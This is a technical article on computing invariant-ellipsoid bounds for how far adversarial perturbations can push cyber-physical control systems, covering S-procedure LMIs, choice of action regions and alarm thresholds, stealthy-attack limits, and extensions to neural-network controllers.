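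Suitable multipliers are always enough to prove the conditional statement. *A Fresh Geometrical Look at the General S-Procedure*, a 2021 paper, calls the procedure lossless when every true statement of this type has suitable multipliers. Foucart and Liao (2021), in *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces*, restate a 1998 theorem by Polyak that the procedure is lossless for two quadratic constraints without linear terms in three or more dimensions, under mild conditions. The ellipsoid and the action region satisfy these conditions, so if e and a have at least three entries between them, a centred ellipsoid is invariant exactly when it satisfies the LMI for some λ. A direct calculation gives the same result for one state and one actuator. For the earlier one-dimensional plant, with closed-loop factor 0.5 and perturbations of size at most 1, λ = 0.5 gives Q = 4, and therefore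 the exact bound |e| ≤ 2.

The slack in e₂ must then come from the invariance requirement. As λ falls towards 0.81, the half-width in e₂ falls towards 0.276, and no invariant ellipse centred at zero can be narrower than that. A narrower ellipse, with half-widths of 3.3 and 0.21, contains every reachable residual but isn't invariant. The point (2.3, 0.15) lies inside it, and a perturbation of 0.1 moves the residual from there to (2.17, 0.175), which lies outside. The adversary can never reach (2.3, 0.15), but an invariant ellipsoid must keep the residual inside from every point it contains, reachable or not.

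### Separate limits on each actuator

Theorem 1 of Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues covers separate limits |aᵢ| ≤ sᵢ on m actuators. Each ratio aᵢ²/sᵢ² is at most 1, so the sum of all m ratios is at most m. They require

V(e⁺) ≤ λV(e) + (1 − λ)(a₁²/s₁² + … + aₘ²/sₘ²),

and the same induction shows that V never exceeds m. The LMI is the one above, with the diagonal matrix R of entries 1/sᵢ² in place of S⁻¹. The theorem minimises −log det P subject to this LMI, and the resulting bound is the set where eᵀPe ≤ m. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues state it for the whole input of a plant, with the open-loop matrix as M, but the algebra is the same for the residual.

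Dividing V by m turns this back into the basic condition with S = mR⁻¹, which is the earlier ellipsoid around the box of permitted perturbations. Replacing the box with this ellipsoid sometimes adds no looseness beyond what any ellipsoidal bound would have. For example, if two separate states are each multiplied by 0.5 at every step and each has its own actuator of limit 1, the true reachable set approaches a square with half-width 2. The theorem gives a circle of radius 2.83, which is the smallest circle around that square.

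In other cases the loss is avoidable. Suppose two actuators with limits 1 and 0.1 both push a single state whose factor is 0.5. The exact bound is 2 × 1.1 = 2.2, but the theorem gives 2.84 because it uses the same multiplier for both actuators. Murguia and colleagues let the optimiser choose a multiplier for each input along with P, but their lemma restricts the range of the multipliers, so the bound in this example can't go below about 2.46. Without that restriction, multipliers that add up to 1 together with λ give exactly 2.2. However, with two or more separately limited actuators, the S-procedure has to combine at least three constraints, and Foucart and Liao note that it is then no longer lossless in general.

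Theorem 1 also states that its ellipsoid "has minimum volume", but the proof supports this only among ellipsoids that satisfy the LMI at the chosen λ. In the two-state example, the smallest area at λ = 0.9 is 0.986, while λ = 0.881 gives 0.957. A still smaller ellipse, with an area of about 0.81, also contains every reachable residual. Its shape matrix has diagonal entries 1.106 and 0.0805 and off-diagonal entry 0.148. It comes from the weighted-sum formula for many terms, with weights that need not shrink by the same factor λ from one term to the next. This ellipse can't be invariant, because its area is smaller than that of any invariant ellipse.

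Later papers do not always keep this qualification. Murguia and colleagues claim minimum volume only among the ellipsoids "generated by Proposition 1", their version of the LMI. In *Impact Sensitivity Analysis of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Against Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Huisman, Murguia and colleagues (2023) apply the same result to attacks on a vehicle's sensors and radio link, but claim minimum volume among all outer ellipsoidal approximations. The example above contradicts that claim but does not affect the containment they rely on for safety.

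### Continuous time and stealthy adversaries

For a plant that changes continuously, the proof has to show that V cannot rise through the value 1. Lemma 1 of Escudero and colleagues does this with three multipliers. Let r(u) ≤ 1 describe the permitted inputs, and let g(x) ≤ 1 describe a normal operating set, the states in which operators expect to see the plant when nothing is wrong. Both sets are ellipsoids and may be centred away from zero. With V now measuring the state x, the lemma asks for non-negative α, β and μ such that the rate of change of V is at most

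−α(V(x) − 1) − β(1 − r(u)) − μ(1 − g(x))

for all x and u. If the input is permitted and the state is in the normal operating set, the last two terms cannot be positive. V therefore cannot grow once it reaches 1, and the ellipsoid holds the state. (Escudero and colleagues write λ for the multiplier called μ here, and Q for the matrix called P.)

The multiplier μ accounts for an adversary that wants to stay unnoticed. With μ = 0, the condition has to hold wherever the state might be. A positive μ relaxes it outside the normal operating set, which leaves more matrices to choose from and can give a smaller ellipsoid. Suppose one tank feeds another and an adversary has to keep the first tank's level within half its reachable range. The adversary may then be able to disturb the second tank only half as much. But the guarantee then holds only while the state stays in the normal operating set. An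 adversary willing to be noticed can push the state out of that set, so Escudero and colleagues treat such attacks by letting the set be the whole state space. The lemma also bounds the state, not the residual. The two are the same if the plant would have rested at zero without the attack. Otherwise, the normal operating set has to be shifted along with the unattacked trajectory before the lemma can bound e.

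Without the normal operating set, and with both ellipsoids centred at zero, the best choice is β = α. For a residual that follows ė = Me + Ba, the condition then reduces to

MQ + QMᵀ + αQ + BSBᵀ/α ⪯ 0.

Dogadin and Peregudin (2025), in *Optimal Control for Minimizing Inescapable Ellipsoids in Linear Periodically Time-Varying Systems*, state that an ellipsoid is invariant if and only if this condition holds for some α > 0. If a controller samples the plant at short intervals h, λ is approximately 1 − αh, and the discrete-time condition turns into this one as h shrinks. They also extend the result to plants whose matrices repeat periodically, such as meshing gears. The ellipsoid and α then vary over the cycle, and keeping α constant can give an ellipsoid that isn't the smallest.

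### Why λ needs its own search

The LMI contains the product λP of two unknowns, so a convex solver cannot choose both at once. The LMI is linear in P once λ is fixed, so the usual remedy is to fix λ, solve for P and repeat with other values. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues and Murguia and colleagues both search over a grid, and *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) also fixes the constant before applying Murguia and colleagues' lemma. The bound is still valid if λ is poorly chosen, but the ellipsoid is larger than necessary, as the table shows.

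Murguia and colleagues argue that the grid can be of reasonable size because λ lies between 0 and 1, but the usable range may be much narrower. If the largest eigenvalue of M has magnitude 0.99, λ must lie between 0.9801 and 1, and a grid with steps of 0.05 finds no certificate. The grid should therefore start at the square of the largest eigenvalue's magnitude.

When the controller is already fixed, a local search can find the best λ. In the series for Q, the trace of each term is a non-negative number times 1/(λⁱ(1 − λ)), which is convex in λ. The trace of Q is therefore convex, so any local minimum is global. For continuous time, Dogadin and Peregudin give an iterative rule for α that converges to the best value from any positive starting guess. Any local minimum of the volume is also global, because the squared volume is a sum of products of the functions 1/(λⁱ(1 − λ)) with non-negative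 coefficients, and the logarithm of such a sum is convex. The best λ differs slightly between the two criteria. In the example, the trace is smallest near λ = 0.895 and the area near λ = 0.881.

The search becomes harder when an engineer chooses the feedback gain K together with the ellipsoid, because each λ then has its own best gain. Earlier researchers had conjectured that the smallest achievable trace is still convex. Peregudin and Furtat (2023) disprove this in *New Dualities in Linear Systems and Optimal Output Control under Bounded Disturbances* with a three-state plant in continuous time, for which the trace has at least two local minima, near α = 0.09 and α = 2.06. A local search that starts near the worse minimum can stop there, and the engineer could not tell from its output that a better gain exists.

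### Bounding what the search has missed

Dinh, Dogadin and Peregudin (2026), in *Globally Certified Invariant-Ellipsoid Control from Data*, close this gap for discrete-time linear systems. They look for the gain that minimises the trace of the ellipsoid's image in a chosen set of outputs, such as position and control effort. Let f(λ) be the smallest trace any gain achieves at λ. Evaluating f at separate points cannot rule out a smaller value between them, so Dinh and colleagues derive a lower bound on f over whole intervals.

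The bound comes from writing f(λ) as a numerator divided by 1 − λ. They prove that the numerator never rises as λ increases, while 1/(1 − λ) always does. On an interval from b to c, the numerator is therefore at least its value at c, and 1/(1 − λ) is at least its value at b. This gives

f(λ) ≥ f(c)(1 − c)/(1 − b) for every λ between b and c.

The inequality requires no assumption about the shape of f. It also holds for a fixed controller, so the two-state example can illustrate it. The trace at λ = 0.9 is 1.138, so the trace is at least 1.138 × 0.10/0.11 ≈ 1.035 for every λ between 0.89 and 0.9. Narrowing the interval to between 0.894 and 0.895 raises the lower bound to 1.124, close to the true minimum of 1.135.

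The algorithm keeps the best controller found so far, whose trace is an upper bound on the optimum, and the smallest of the interval bounds is a lower bound. In each round, it halves the interval with the smallest lower bound and evaluates f at the midpoint. It does not need to search values of λ close to 1, because f grows without limit there and those values cannot improve on the best controller found. Dinh and colleagues prove that the two bounds come within any chosen tolerance of each other after finitely many evaluations. This holds even when no best λ exists, as in a one-state system where f(λ) = 1/(1 − λ) decreases towards 1 as λ falls towards zero but never reaches it.

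Each gain also has to pass its own stability check. The algorithm approaches the best gain for a given λ by repeated updates, but small updates do not prove that the current gain stabilizes the system. In one test, successive values differed by only 10⁻¹⁴, but the gain left the system unstable. The algorithm rejected the gain because the equation for its long-run cost had a negative solution.

The main numerical test is a position and velocity system sampled every 0.2 time units, with an unknown bounded acceleration. With a tolerance of 0.001, the certified search evaluated 92 values of λ and returned 0.5572. The trace was 0.30564, against a proven lower bound of 0.30465. Two ordinary local searches found practically the same controller in 12 and 13 evaluations. With the faster of the two ways of computing f, the certified search took about 59 milliseconds and the local search about 9, but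 only the certified search proved that no other controller could lower the trace by more than 0.001.

That proof assumes exact arithmetic and exact measurements of the system, including the disturbances during data collection, so an engineer with noisy data cannot rely on it as it stands. The certified gap compares invariant ellipsoids by trace and does not limit how much larger the best of them is than the true reachable set.

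## How does the bound depend on the confidence region of the action?

The bounds so far assume a given shape matrix S for the action region, but an engineer has to derive S from a source such as an actuator's data sheet, an alarm threshold or a record of past actions. For a linear loop, simple rules describe how a change in S affects the bound. Whether an adversary would stay inside the region depends on which source the region came from.

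### Scaling rules

Enlarging the action region cannot shrink the true residual reachable set, because the larger region still allows every perturbation sequence that the smaller one did. This argument doesn't rely on linearity, so it also holds for nonlinear systems.

A computed ellipsoid does not always follow this rule. If λ stays fixed, a larger S never makes the ellipsoid narrower in any direction. But if the method chooses a new λ for the larger region, the ellipsoid can become narrower in some directions. Suppose the ellipse carried forward from earlier steps is a circle of radius 1, and the new perturbation can shift only e₂, by at most 1. The trace-optimal λ is 0.586, and the new ellipse has a half-width of 2.03 in e₂. If the perturbation can also shift e₁, so that it fills a circle of radius 1, the trace-optimal λ becomes 0.5 and the half-width in e₂ drops to 2. Both ellipses are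 valid bounds, but the true half-width in e₂ is 2 in both cases, so the first ellipse is slightly too wide in that direction.

The lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are exactly proportional to the radius of the confidence region. Multiplying the radius by c replaces S with c²S. If the current shape matrix Q is also replaced with c²Q, both terms in the formula for the next step are multiplied by c². The trace-optimal λ stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of the two terms' traces. Since the residual starts at zero, it follows by induction that every later shape matrix is multiplied by c², which makes every axis c times as long.

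Invariant ellipsoids scale in the same way. Replacing S with c²S and P with P/c² divides every block of the matrix inequality by c², so a certificate for one radius gives a certificate for any other, with the same λ. When all actuators have the same limit, Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues solve the inequality once and rescale the result. They bound the square of each input by γ, so quadrupling γ doubles the ellipsoid's axes. In the five-state platoon, this would multiply the volume by 32.

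The scaling rule applies only to the part of the deviation that the attack causes. If process noise contributes 0.5 to a half-width and the attack contributes 1, doubling the action region raises the total from 1.5 to 2.5, not to 3.

The region's orientation matters too, because S enters the calculation only through BSBᵀ. Suppose two actuators push the same state with equal strength, each can deviate by at most s, and S has off-diagonal entries ρs². Then BSBᵀ = 2s²(1 + ρ), and the largest combined push is the square root of this. If ρ = 0.9, the largest push is 1.95s. If ρ = −0.9, the two deviations mostly cancel and it is 0.45s. An engineer who knows only the separate limits has to allow for 2s in both cases.

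The plant then amplifies some directions more than others. In the two-state example, M = diag(0.9, 0.5), so a constant push of size 1 on each state eventually moves e₁ by 10 and e₂ by 2. If each state has its own actuator and the action region is an ellipse with half-lengths 0.1 and 0.01, the limits on the residual depend on which actuator the long axis belongs to. The residual can approach 1 in e₁ and 0.02 in e₂ if it is the actuator for e₁, or 0.1 in e₁ and 0.2 in e₂ if it is the actuator for e₂.

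An off-centre region moves the ellipsoid without changing its size or shape. In a long attack, the ellipsoid's centre follows c⁺ = Mc + Bā and converges to (I − M)⁻¹Bā, where I is the identity matrix. In the earlier example with a between 0 and 0.2, the centre approaches (1, 0.2), and e₁ stays between 0 and 2. The centred region |a| ≤ 0.2 contains the true one and could be used instead, but it doubles the width of the range for e₁, which becomes −2 to 2.

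### Limits set by hardware

The most reliable basis for an action region is a physical limit. Besides an engine's torque, Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues mention the power that can flow into an electrical system and the flow rate of an inlet pipe. Such a limit holds no matter how the adversary got in, because it applies after every point where someone could change the command.

However, hardware limits the total action, not the perturbation. Suppose an actuator can deliver anything from −1 to 1 and the controller asks for 0.6. The adversary can change the action by anything from −1.6 to 0.4, a range centred at −0.6. This range moves as the controller's command changes with the state. A fixed region that covers every command between −1 and 1 must allow perturbations of up to 2 in either direction. By the scaling rule, the ellipsoid is then twice as wide as it would be if the actuator's limit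 were mistaken for a limit on the perturbation.

Trodden and colleagues assume a fixed split of the actuator range, with a share α for the adversary, which keeps the action region centred and constant. But the hardware by itself limits only the total, so the split needs its own justification, such as a separate limiter on each channel.

For a stable plant, the share that the controller can tolerate depends on how far the state may safely move. Let ρ now be the plant's dominant eigenvalue, which Trodden and colleagues assume is real and positive. Let H be the extent of the target region along the matching eigenvector, divided by how far the actuators can push the state in that direction in one step. If ρ is below 1, no control law can guarantee that the state stays in the target region once α exceeds (1 + H(1 − ρ))/2, provided this value is below 1. For ρ = 0.9, the threshold is 55 per cent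 when H = 1 and 75 per cent when H = 5.

### Regions estimated from data

If a learned controller draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution with covariance C, S can also be set to qC, which gives a 95 per cent confidence region for the deviation from the mean. The factor q is 3.84 for one actuator, 5.99 for two and 7.81 for three.

Engineers can also measure how much a policy's actions vary. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a robot arm whose policy acts on camera images. Moving the camera slightly changes the images and therefore the actions. For each of 200 starting configurations, they drew one random camera displacement, with rotations of up to 1 degree and shifts of up to 1 millimetre along each axis, and recorded the largest change in any continuous action coordinate over a set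 of 16 states. Their 99 per cent radius is the second largest of the 200 values.

Across three training runs, the median radius was 0.191 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.111 after training that also penalised the spread of possible actions. In 100 new configurations, 99 to 100 per cent of the changes stayed within the radius. This result is useful for a camera that slips at random, because the guarantee assumes displacements drawn from the calibration distribution. Someone who could choose the displacement would look for the worst one within the same limits, which could be among those the 99 per cent radius leaves out.

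### Why a confidence region doesn't bind an adversary

The invariance proof requires the action a to stay in the confidence region at every step. The region describes ordinary variation, and a probability statement about past or unaltered actions cannot guarantee that a will always stay inside it.

Suppose that in the two-state example the ordinary deviations of the action are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, and that 95 per cent of them are no larger than 0.1 in magnitude. Using |a| ≤ 0.1 as the action region gives a half-width of 1 in e₁, which is correct only for an adversary that can choose any perturbation up to 0.1 and none beyond it. In ordinary operation, random deviations partly cancel, so in the long run e₁ stays within 0.23 for 95 per cent of the time. An adversary that is not limited to 0.1 can exceed the bound. Applying a = 0.3 at every step drives e₁ towards 3, and larger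 perturbations drive it proportionally further.

Some component in the loop has to enforce that limit. A saturating actuator clips larger commands, a projection step replaces a command outside the region with the nearest one inside, and a gate rejects such a command and sends a permitted substitute. Each must act between the adversary and the plant. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues note that malware on the controller can carry out the same attacks as an intruder on the network. Such malware could switch off a limit that exists only in the controller's software.

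To enforce a region around the policy's action, a gate also has to compute the region's centre, which requires its own trusted copy of the policy and a trusted measurement of the state. If the adversary can falsify the measurement, it can move the centre so that a harmful command falls inside the region.

With a randomised policy, the perturbation can be larger than the gate's tolerance. Suppose a gate accepts any action within 0.1 of the policy's mean. The policy may draw an action 0.1 below the mean, and the adversary may replace it with one 0.1 above, so the perturbation can be as large as 0.2. The half-width of 1 in e₁ is correct if the engineer compares the attacked system with one that always applies the mean action. If the engineer compares it with one that applies the actions the policy would have drawn and the gate would have passed, the ellipsoid has to be twice as large.

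Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets*, check control inputs against an ellipsoid to detect sensor attacks that the ordinary fault detector misses. An input outside the ellipsoid indicates that such an attack is driving the plant towards dangerous states. The monitor raises an alarm but does not limit the input, so it would enforce an action region only if the system also blocked inputs outside the ellipsoid.

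### What a higher probability costs

A larger confidence region may not solve the problem. The table shows how the invariant ellipse for λ = 0.9 in the two-state example changes as the region grows from a 95 per cent Gaussian radius of 0.1.

| Region for the ordinary deviations | Radius of region | Half-width in e₁ | Half-width in e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 95% at each step | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
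| Gaussian, 99% at each step | 0.131 | 1.31 | 0.49 |
| Gaussian, 95% jointly over 100 steps | 0.178 | 1.78 | 0.66 |
| Any distribution with the same mean and variance, 95% at each step | 0.228 | 2.28 | 0.85 |
| Any distribution with the same mean and variance, 95% jointly over 100 steps | 2.28 | 22.8 | 8.49 |

Each row follows from the scaling rule. The 95 and 99 per cent limits of a Gaussian lie 1.96 and 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, so going from 95 to 99 per cent multiplies every axis by 1.31.

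A region that contains 95 per cent of deviations at each step will rarely contain every deviation in a long sequence. Over 100 independent steps, the probability that at least one falls outside is 99.4 per cent. To cover all 100 steps jointly, an engineer can use the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Allowing a failure probability of 0.05 per cent at each step keeps the total within 5 per cent, whether or not the steps are independent. For a Gaussian, the region must then extend 3.48 standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.78 times the original radius.

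Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) draw the same distinction in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. They require a single probability to cover the whole time a system operates, unlike methods that limit the chance of a collision separately at each step. Their ellipsoids use the same sum formula as the step-by-step method but enclose the errors of a learned model of the plant. A confidence region suits these errors better than it suits altered actions, because nobody chooses the model's errors to cause harm.

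For Gaussian deviations, the joint radius grows slowly with the length of the run, from 2.07 times the original for 1,000 steps to 2.78 times for a million. But no finite radius is enough for an unlimited run, since independent Gaussian deviations eventually exceed any fixed limit. An ellipsoid that holds for all time therefore needs an action region that the actions never leave, even when there is no adversary.

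The assumption of a Gaussian distribution matters more than the choice of percentage. If an engineer knows only the mean and variance, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of a deviation of k standard deviations or more to 1/k². A 95 per cent guarantee then requires k = √20, or 4.47, which is 2.28 times the Gaussian radius. No smaller radius works for every distribution, because a deviation that is zero 95 per cent of the time and otherwise 4.47 standard deviations in either direction reaches the limit exactly. If the distribution also has a single peak at its mean, Gauss's inequality reduces the factor to 1.52.

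Combining Chebyshev's inequality with the union bound over 100 steps gives a radius of 44.7 standard deviations, 22.8 times the original. A bound this large is unlikely to be useful.

None of these larger regions constrains an adversary by itself. If a gate enforces the region, the percentage determines how often the gate interferes with honest actions. A gate at the 95 per cent radius rejects one honest action in twenty. Widening it to the joint radius for 100 steps lets at least 95 per cent of honest 100-step runs pass without interference, but it also lets the adversary push the residual 1.78 times as far.

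### Can an alarm hold the adversary inside the region?

A gate may be unnecessary if a detector flags large changes to the action. An adversary who wants to stay hidden then has to keep its changes small, so the alarm threshold determines the action region.

Hashemi and colleagues work this out for an adversary who can rewrite every sensor reading. The alarm sounds when rᵀΣ⁻¹r exceeds a threshold θ, where r is the detector residual and Σ is its covariance in normal operation. An adversary who never triggers the alarm can produce exactly the residuals in the ellipsoid with shape matrix θΣ. The false readings gradually pull the controller's state estimate away from the true state. If the plant is stable without feedback, the part of the estimation error due to the attack stays inside another ellipsoid, with shape matrix Z.

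The controller applies its gain K to the estimate, so an estimation error changes the action by −K times that error. The action region therefore has S = KZKᵀ, and the methods for an added perturbation then apply. By the scaling rule, every axis is proportional to √θ. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* also treats the detector residual as an input confined to an ellipsoid, alongside the disturbances.

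The reasoning is sound if the adversary never triggers the alarm. But Gaussian noise sometimes triggers it without any attack, at 5 per cent of steps in Hashemi and colleagues' example. An adversary can exploit this by keeping the detector's statistic at the threshold for 95 per cent of steps and exceeding the threshold by any amount in the rest. The alarm rate then looks normal, but the reachable set is unbounded. In their simulations, the set grew noticeably once the statistic reached ten times the threshold during those 5 per cent of steps.

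If the adversary controls both the actuators and the sensors, the alarm places no limit on S, even if it never sounds by accident. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli, 2022) describes how such an adversary can add any perturbation to the actions, calculate its effect on the sensor readings and subtract that effect. In a linear system, the readings then have exactly the same probability distribution as in normal operation, so no threshold on them can reveal the attack. Griffioen and colleagues therefore calculate how long the system can remain under attack before operators have to restore components they trust.

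They also point out that detecting an attack does not make a system safe unless a response follows. In the two-state example, a single perturbation of size 1 moves e₁ as far in one step as perturbations of up to 0.1 could ever move it, and this happens before an alarm based on the state could sound.

*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) examines a detector that should favour the defender. The disturbances have a hard limit, and the operator sets the threshold just high enough to avoid all false alarms. An attacker who replaces the sensor readings and stays below the threshold produces detector residuals no larger than ordinary disturbances could cause. The paper still proves that its bound on the estimation error under attack is never smaller than its bound without an attack. The two bounds are equal only if the disturbance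 that causes the largest error also causes the largest detector residual, which is rare in practice.

A one-state system shows why. Let the plant follow ẋ = −x + d, let the sensor read x + n, and let the observer that estimates the state have a gain of 1. The disturbances d and n are at most 1 in size. Without an attack, the estimation error never exceeds 1 and the detector residual never exceeds 2. The residual gets close to 2 only when the sensor noise keeps one sign for some time and then suddenly changes it, so it cannot stay there. An adversary who rewrites the readings can hold the residual at 2 indefinitely, and the estimation error can then approach 3.

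Stafström and colleagues suggest that protecting a system in this sense generally requires a threshold low enough to cause some false alarms. In the one-state example, the error under attack can reach 1 plus the threshold. Lowering the threshold lowers this limit, but it stays above the ordinary value of 1 for any threshold above zero.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

If the threshold sets the size of the region, uncertainty about the noise affects both the security bound and the false-alarm rate. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) studies the trade-off between the two for noise whose distribution is unknown except for its mean and covariance. It defines a stealthy attack as one that always keeps the detector's statistic at or below the threshold, so the detector acts as a set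 constraint.

The threshold θ comes from a version of Chebyshev's inequality for several sensors. If r has mean zero and covariance Σ, the average value of rᵀΣ⁻¹r equals the number of sensors, whatever the distribution, so the probability that it exceeds θ is at most the number of sensors divided by θ. With two sensors and a target of 5 per cent false alarms, this gives θ = 2/0.05 = 40. The usual chi-squared threshold, which assumes Gaussian noise, is 5.99.

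Renganathan and colleagues tested both thresholds on a simulated plant with two states and two sensors. They ran 100,000 trials with Gaussian noise and another 100,000 with noise from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often.

| Threshold | False alarms with Gaussian noise | False alarms with Student's t noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5.99, assuming Gaussian noise | 5% | 29.81% |
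| 40, for any distribution | 0% | 0.83% |

The stated set-up does not easily explain the figure of 29.81 per cent. If the detector residual followed a two-dimensional Student's t distribution with the assumed covariance, it would exceed the lower threshold only about 6 per cent of the time, though the inequality allows up to 2/5.99, or 33 per cent, for the worst possible distribution. The experiment supports the claim that a wrong assumption about the noise can cause extra false alarms, but 29.81 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how many to expect from heavy-tailed noise.

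The higher threshold multiplies the radius of the region open to a hidden adversary by √(40/5.99), or 2.58, and every axis of the ellipsoid that bounds the attack's effect grows by the same factor. Renganathan and colleagues found that the trace of the bounding ellipsoid is inversely proportional to the target false-alarm rate. This follows from the scaling rule because, in their example, they cut off the process noise by the same method, so the threshold and the noise limit both equal 2 divided by the target rate. Reducing the rate from 5 to 1 per cent multiplies both by five and makes every axis 2.24 times as long.

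They suggest that knowing more about the noise, such as that its distribution is symmetric or has a single peak, would allow a lower threshold. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* uses recorded samples instead. It considers every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the recorded one. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It then designs the detector to minimise the effect of stealthy attacks while keeping the false-alarm rate below its target for all these distributions.

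The attacks in that analysis must still affect the detector residual. The analysis sets to zero any part of an attack that has no effect on the residual. The reachable set therefore leaves out attacks like the one Griffioen and colleagues describe, in which the adversary removes every effect of its actions from the sensor readings.

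## What changes when the controller is a neural network or the plant is nonlinear?

A linear controller corrects a residual e by Ke wherever the plant happens to be. A neural policy π corrects it by π(x̄ + e) − π(x̄), the difference between its action in the attacked state and its action in the unattacked state x̄. If the plant is still linear and the adversary adds a to the action, the residual follows

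e⁺ = Ae + B(π(x̄ + e) − π(x̄)) + Ba.

The disturbance cancels as before, but x̄ doesn't. The policy may correct a residual strongly in one part of the state space and barely in another, so a bound has to hold for every x̄ the unattacked system might reach.

### One more multiplier

Most of the linear method survives if the policy's response splits into a linear part and a small remainder r:

π(x̄ + e) − π(x̄) = Ke + r, with ‖r‖ ≤ L‖e‖.

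Here K is any fixed gain, such as the policy's slope at the target state, and L bounds how fast π(x) − Kx can change with x. With M = A + BK, the residual follows e⁺ = Me + B(r + a). The remainder r enters the plant through the same channel as the adversary's perturbation a, but the bound on r grows with the size of e.

The S-procedure can take in this new constraint with one more multiplier, τ ≥ 0. The condition becomes

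V(e⁺) ≤ λV(e) + (1 − λ)aᵀS⁻¹a − τ(L²eᵀe − rᵀr) for all e, r and a.

The last bracket is never negative for a remainder that the policy can produce, so the old inequality follows and the old induction applies. Collecting the terms in e, r and a gives a matrix with three rows of blocks instead of two:

[ λP − τL²I − MᵀPM, −MᵀPB, −MᵀPB ; −BᵀPM, τI − BᵀPB, −BᵀPB ; −BᵀPM, −BᵀPB, (1 − λ)S⁻¹ − BᵀPB ] ⪰ 0.

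For a fixed λ, this is linear in P and τ together, so a convex solver finds both at once.

A plant with one state shows how much the remainder costs. Let

e⁺ = 0.8e + 0.5(r + a), with |a| ≤ 0.2.

The size of e⁺ is at most (0.8 + 0.5L)|e| + 0.1, so the residual never exceeds 0.1/(0.2 − 0.5L) when L < 0.4. This bound is 0.5 for L = 0 and 1.0 for L = 0.2. The matrix inequality gives the same values, with the certificate P = 1, λ = 0.9 and τ = 2.5 for L = 0.2. The certificate is valid because the diagonal matrix with entries 0.8, 2.5 and 2.5, minus the outer product of (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) with itself, is positive semidefinite. This follows from 0.8²/0.8 + 0.5²/2.5 + 0.5²/2.5 = 1.

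For L = 0.4 the denominator is zero and this argument gives no bound. A remainder of r = 0.4e would cancel all the damping and leave e⁺ = e + 0.5a, so an adversary could push e further from zero by 0.1 at every step. The real policy may be much better. If its remainder were r = −0.4e, the feedback would be stronger than K alone and the residual would stay within 0.25. The argument uses only the size of r, so it must cover both cases.

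### Why the bound is local

Most of the networks discussed here use the ReLU activation, max(0, z). A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant L over the whole state space. The steepest piece determines L, even if the plant never reaches the states where that piece applies. L is usually smaller over a smaller region of states.

The value of L is valid only if the residual stays in the region, and the proof that it stays there uses L. Induction keeps the proof from being circular. We choose a region, compute L for it, solve for the ellipsoid, and check that the ellipsoid, placed around any x̄ the system may visit, fits inside the region. The residual starts at zero, which is inside the ellipsoid. Whenever the residual is in the ellipsoid, L is valid, so the next residual is in the ellipsoid too.

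Suppose the remainder in the one-state example is r = 0.1e² and the unattacked plant rests at zero. If |e| ≤ d, then L = 0.1d, and the bound is 0.1/(0.2 − 0.05d). The check succeeds if this bound is at most d.

| Assumed limit d | L | Resulting bound | Does the check succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.571 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.588 | Yes |
| 2.0 | 0.20 | 1.000 | Yes |
| 3.5 | 0.35 | 4.000 | No |

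The check succeeds for any d between 0.586 and 3.414. It can therefore fail because the region is too small or too large, so one failure does not mean that no bound exists.

The scaling rule for linear loops also does not hold. Doubling the perturbation limit from 0.2 to 0.4 more than triples the smallest certified bound, from 0.586 to 2. Both values are exact, since a constant push can bring the residual arbitrarily close to them. Above 0.4, a constant push makes the residual grow without limit, so no bound exists.

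### Lipschitz constants and quadratic constraints

The simplest way to get a valid L is to multiply together the largest gain of each layer in the network. This bound is often very loose, because it treats every layer as amplifying in its worst direction at the same time. For example, take two layers with weight matrices diag(2, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 2) and a ReLU between them. The product of their gains is 4, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0.2, because the first layer shrinks the signal that the second enlarges. Measuring slopes at sampled points can miss the steepest piece and underestimate the constant, so it cannot support a certificate.

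Any single number L also leaves out the direction of the remainder. Suppose the policy in the one-state example is Kx − 0.4 max(0, x). The remainder can be as large as 0.4|e|, so an argument that uses only its size fails. But this remainder always opposes the residual, so the loop multiplies e by a factor between 0.6 and 0.8, and the bound is 0.5.

Quadratic constraints keep this information for each neuron. When the input of a ReLU changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δy between 0 and Δz, which means that

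Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0.

Let the policy have one hidden layer, with input weights W₁ and output weights W₂. The input changes are then the entries of W₁e, and the residual follows e⁺ = Ae + BW₂Δy + Ba. The condition for an invariant ellipsoid becomes

V(e⁺) ≤ λV(e) + (1 − λ)aᵀS⁻¹a − Σ τᵢΔyᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δyᵢ),

with one multiplier τᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron. This is again an LMI for fixed λ. It needs neither K nor L, and if it has a solution, the bound holds for every x̄ and every size of residual.

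However, it has no solution if the plant is unstable without feedback, because the constraints allow Δy = 0 for all neurons, as if the whole network were switched off, which leaves e⁺ = Ae + Ba. An engineer has to return to a limited region and find which neurons stay switched on there. For those neurons, Δy equals Δz exactly, so the calculation includes their feedback again.

Reach-SDP (Hu, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2020) applies quadratic constraints to a linear plant with a neural controller. At each time step, it solves one semidefinite programme (an optimisation with LMI constraints) to find an ellipsoid or polytope that contains the next reachable set. It constrains the activations rather than changes in them, so it bounds the state and not the residual.

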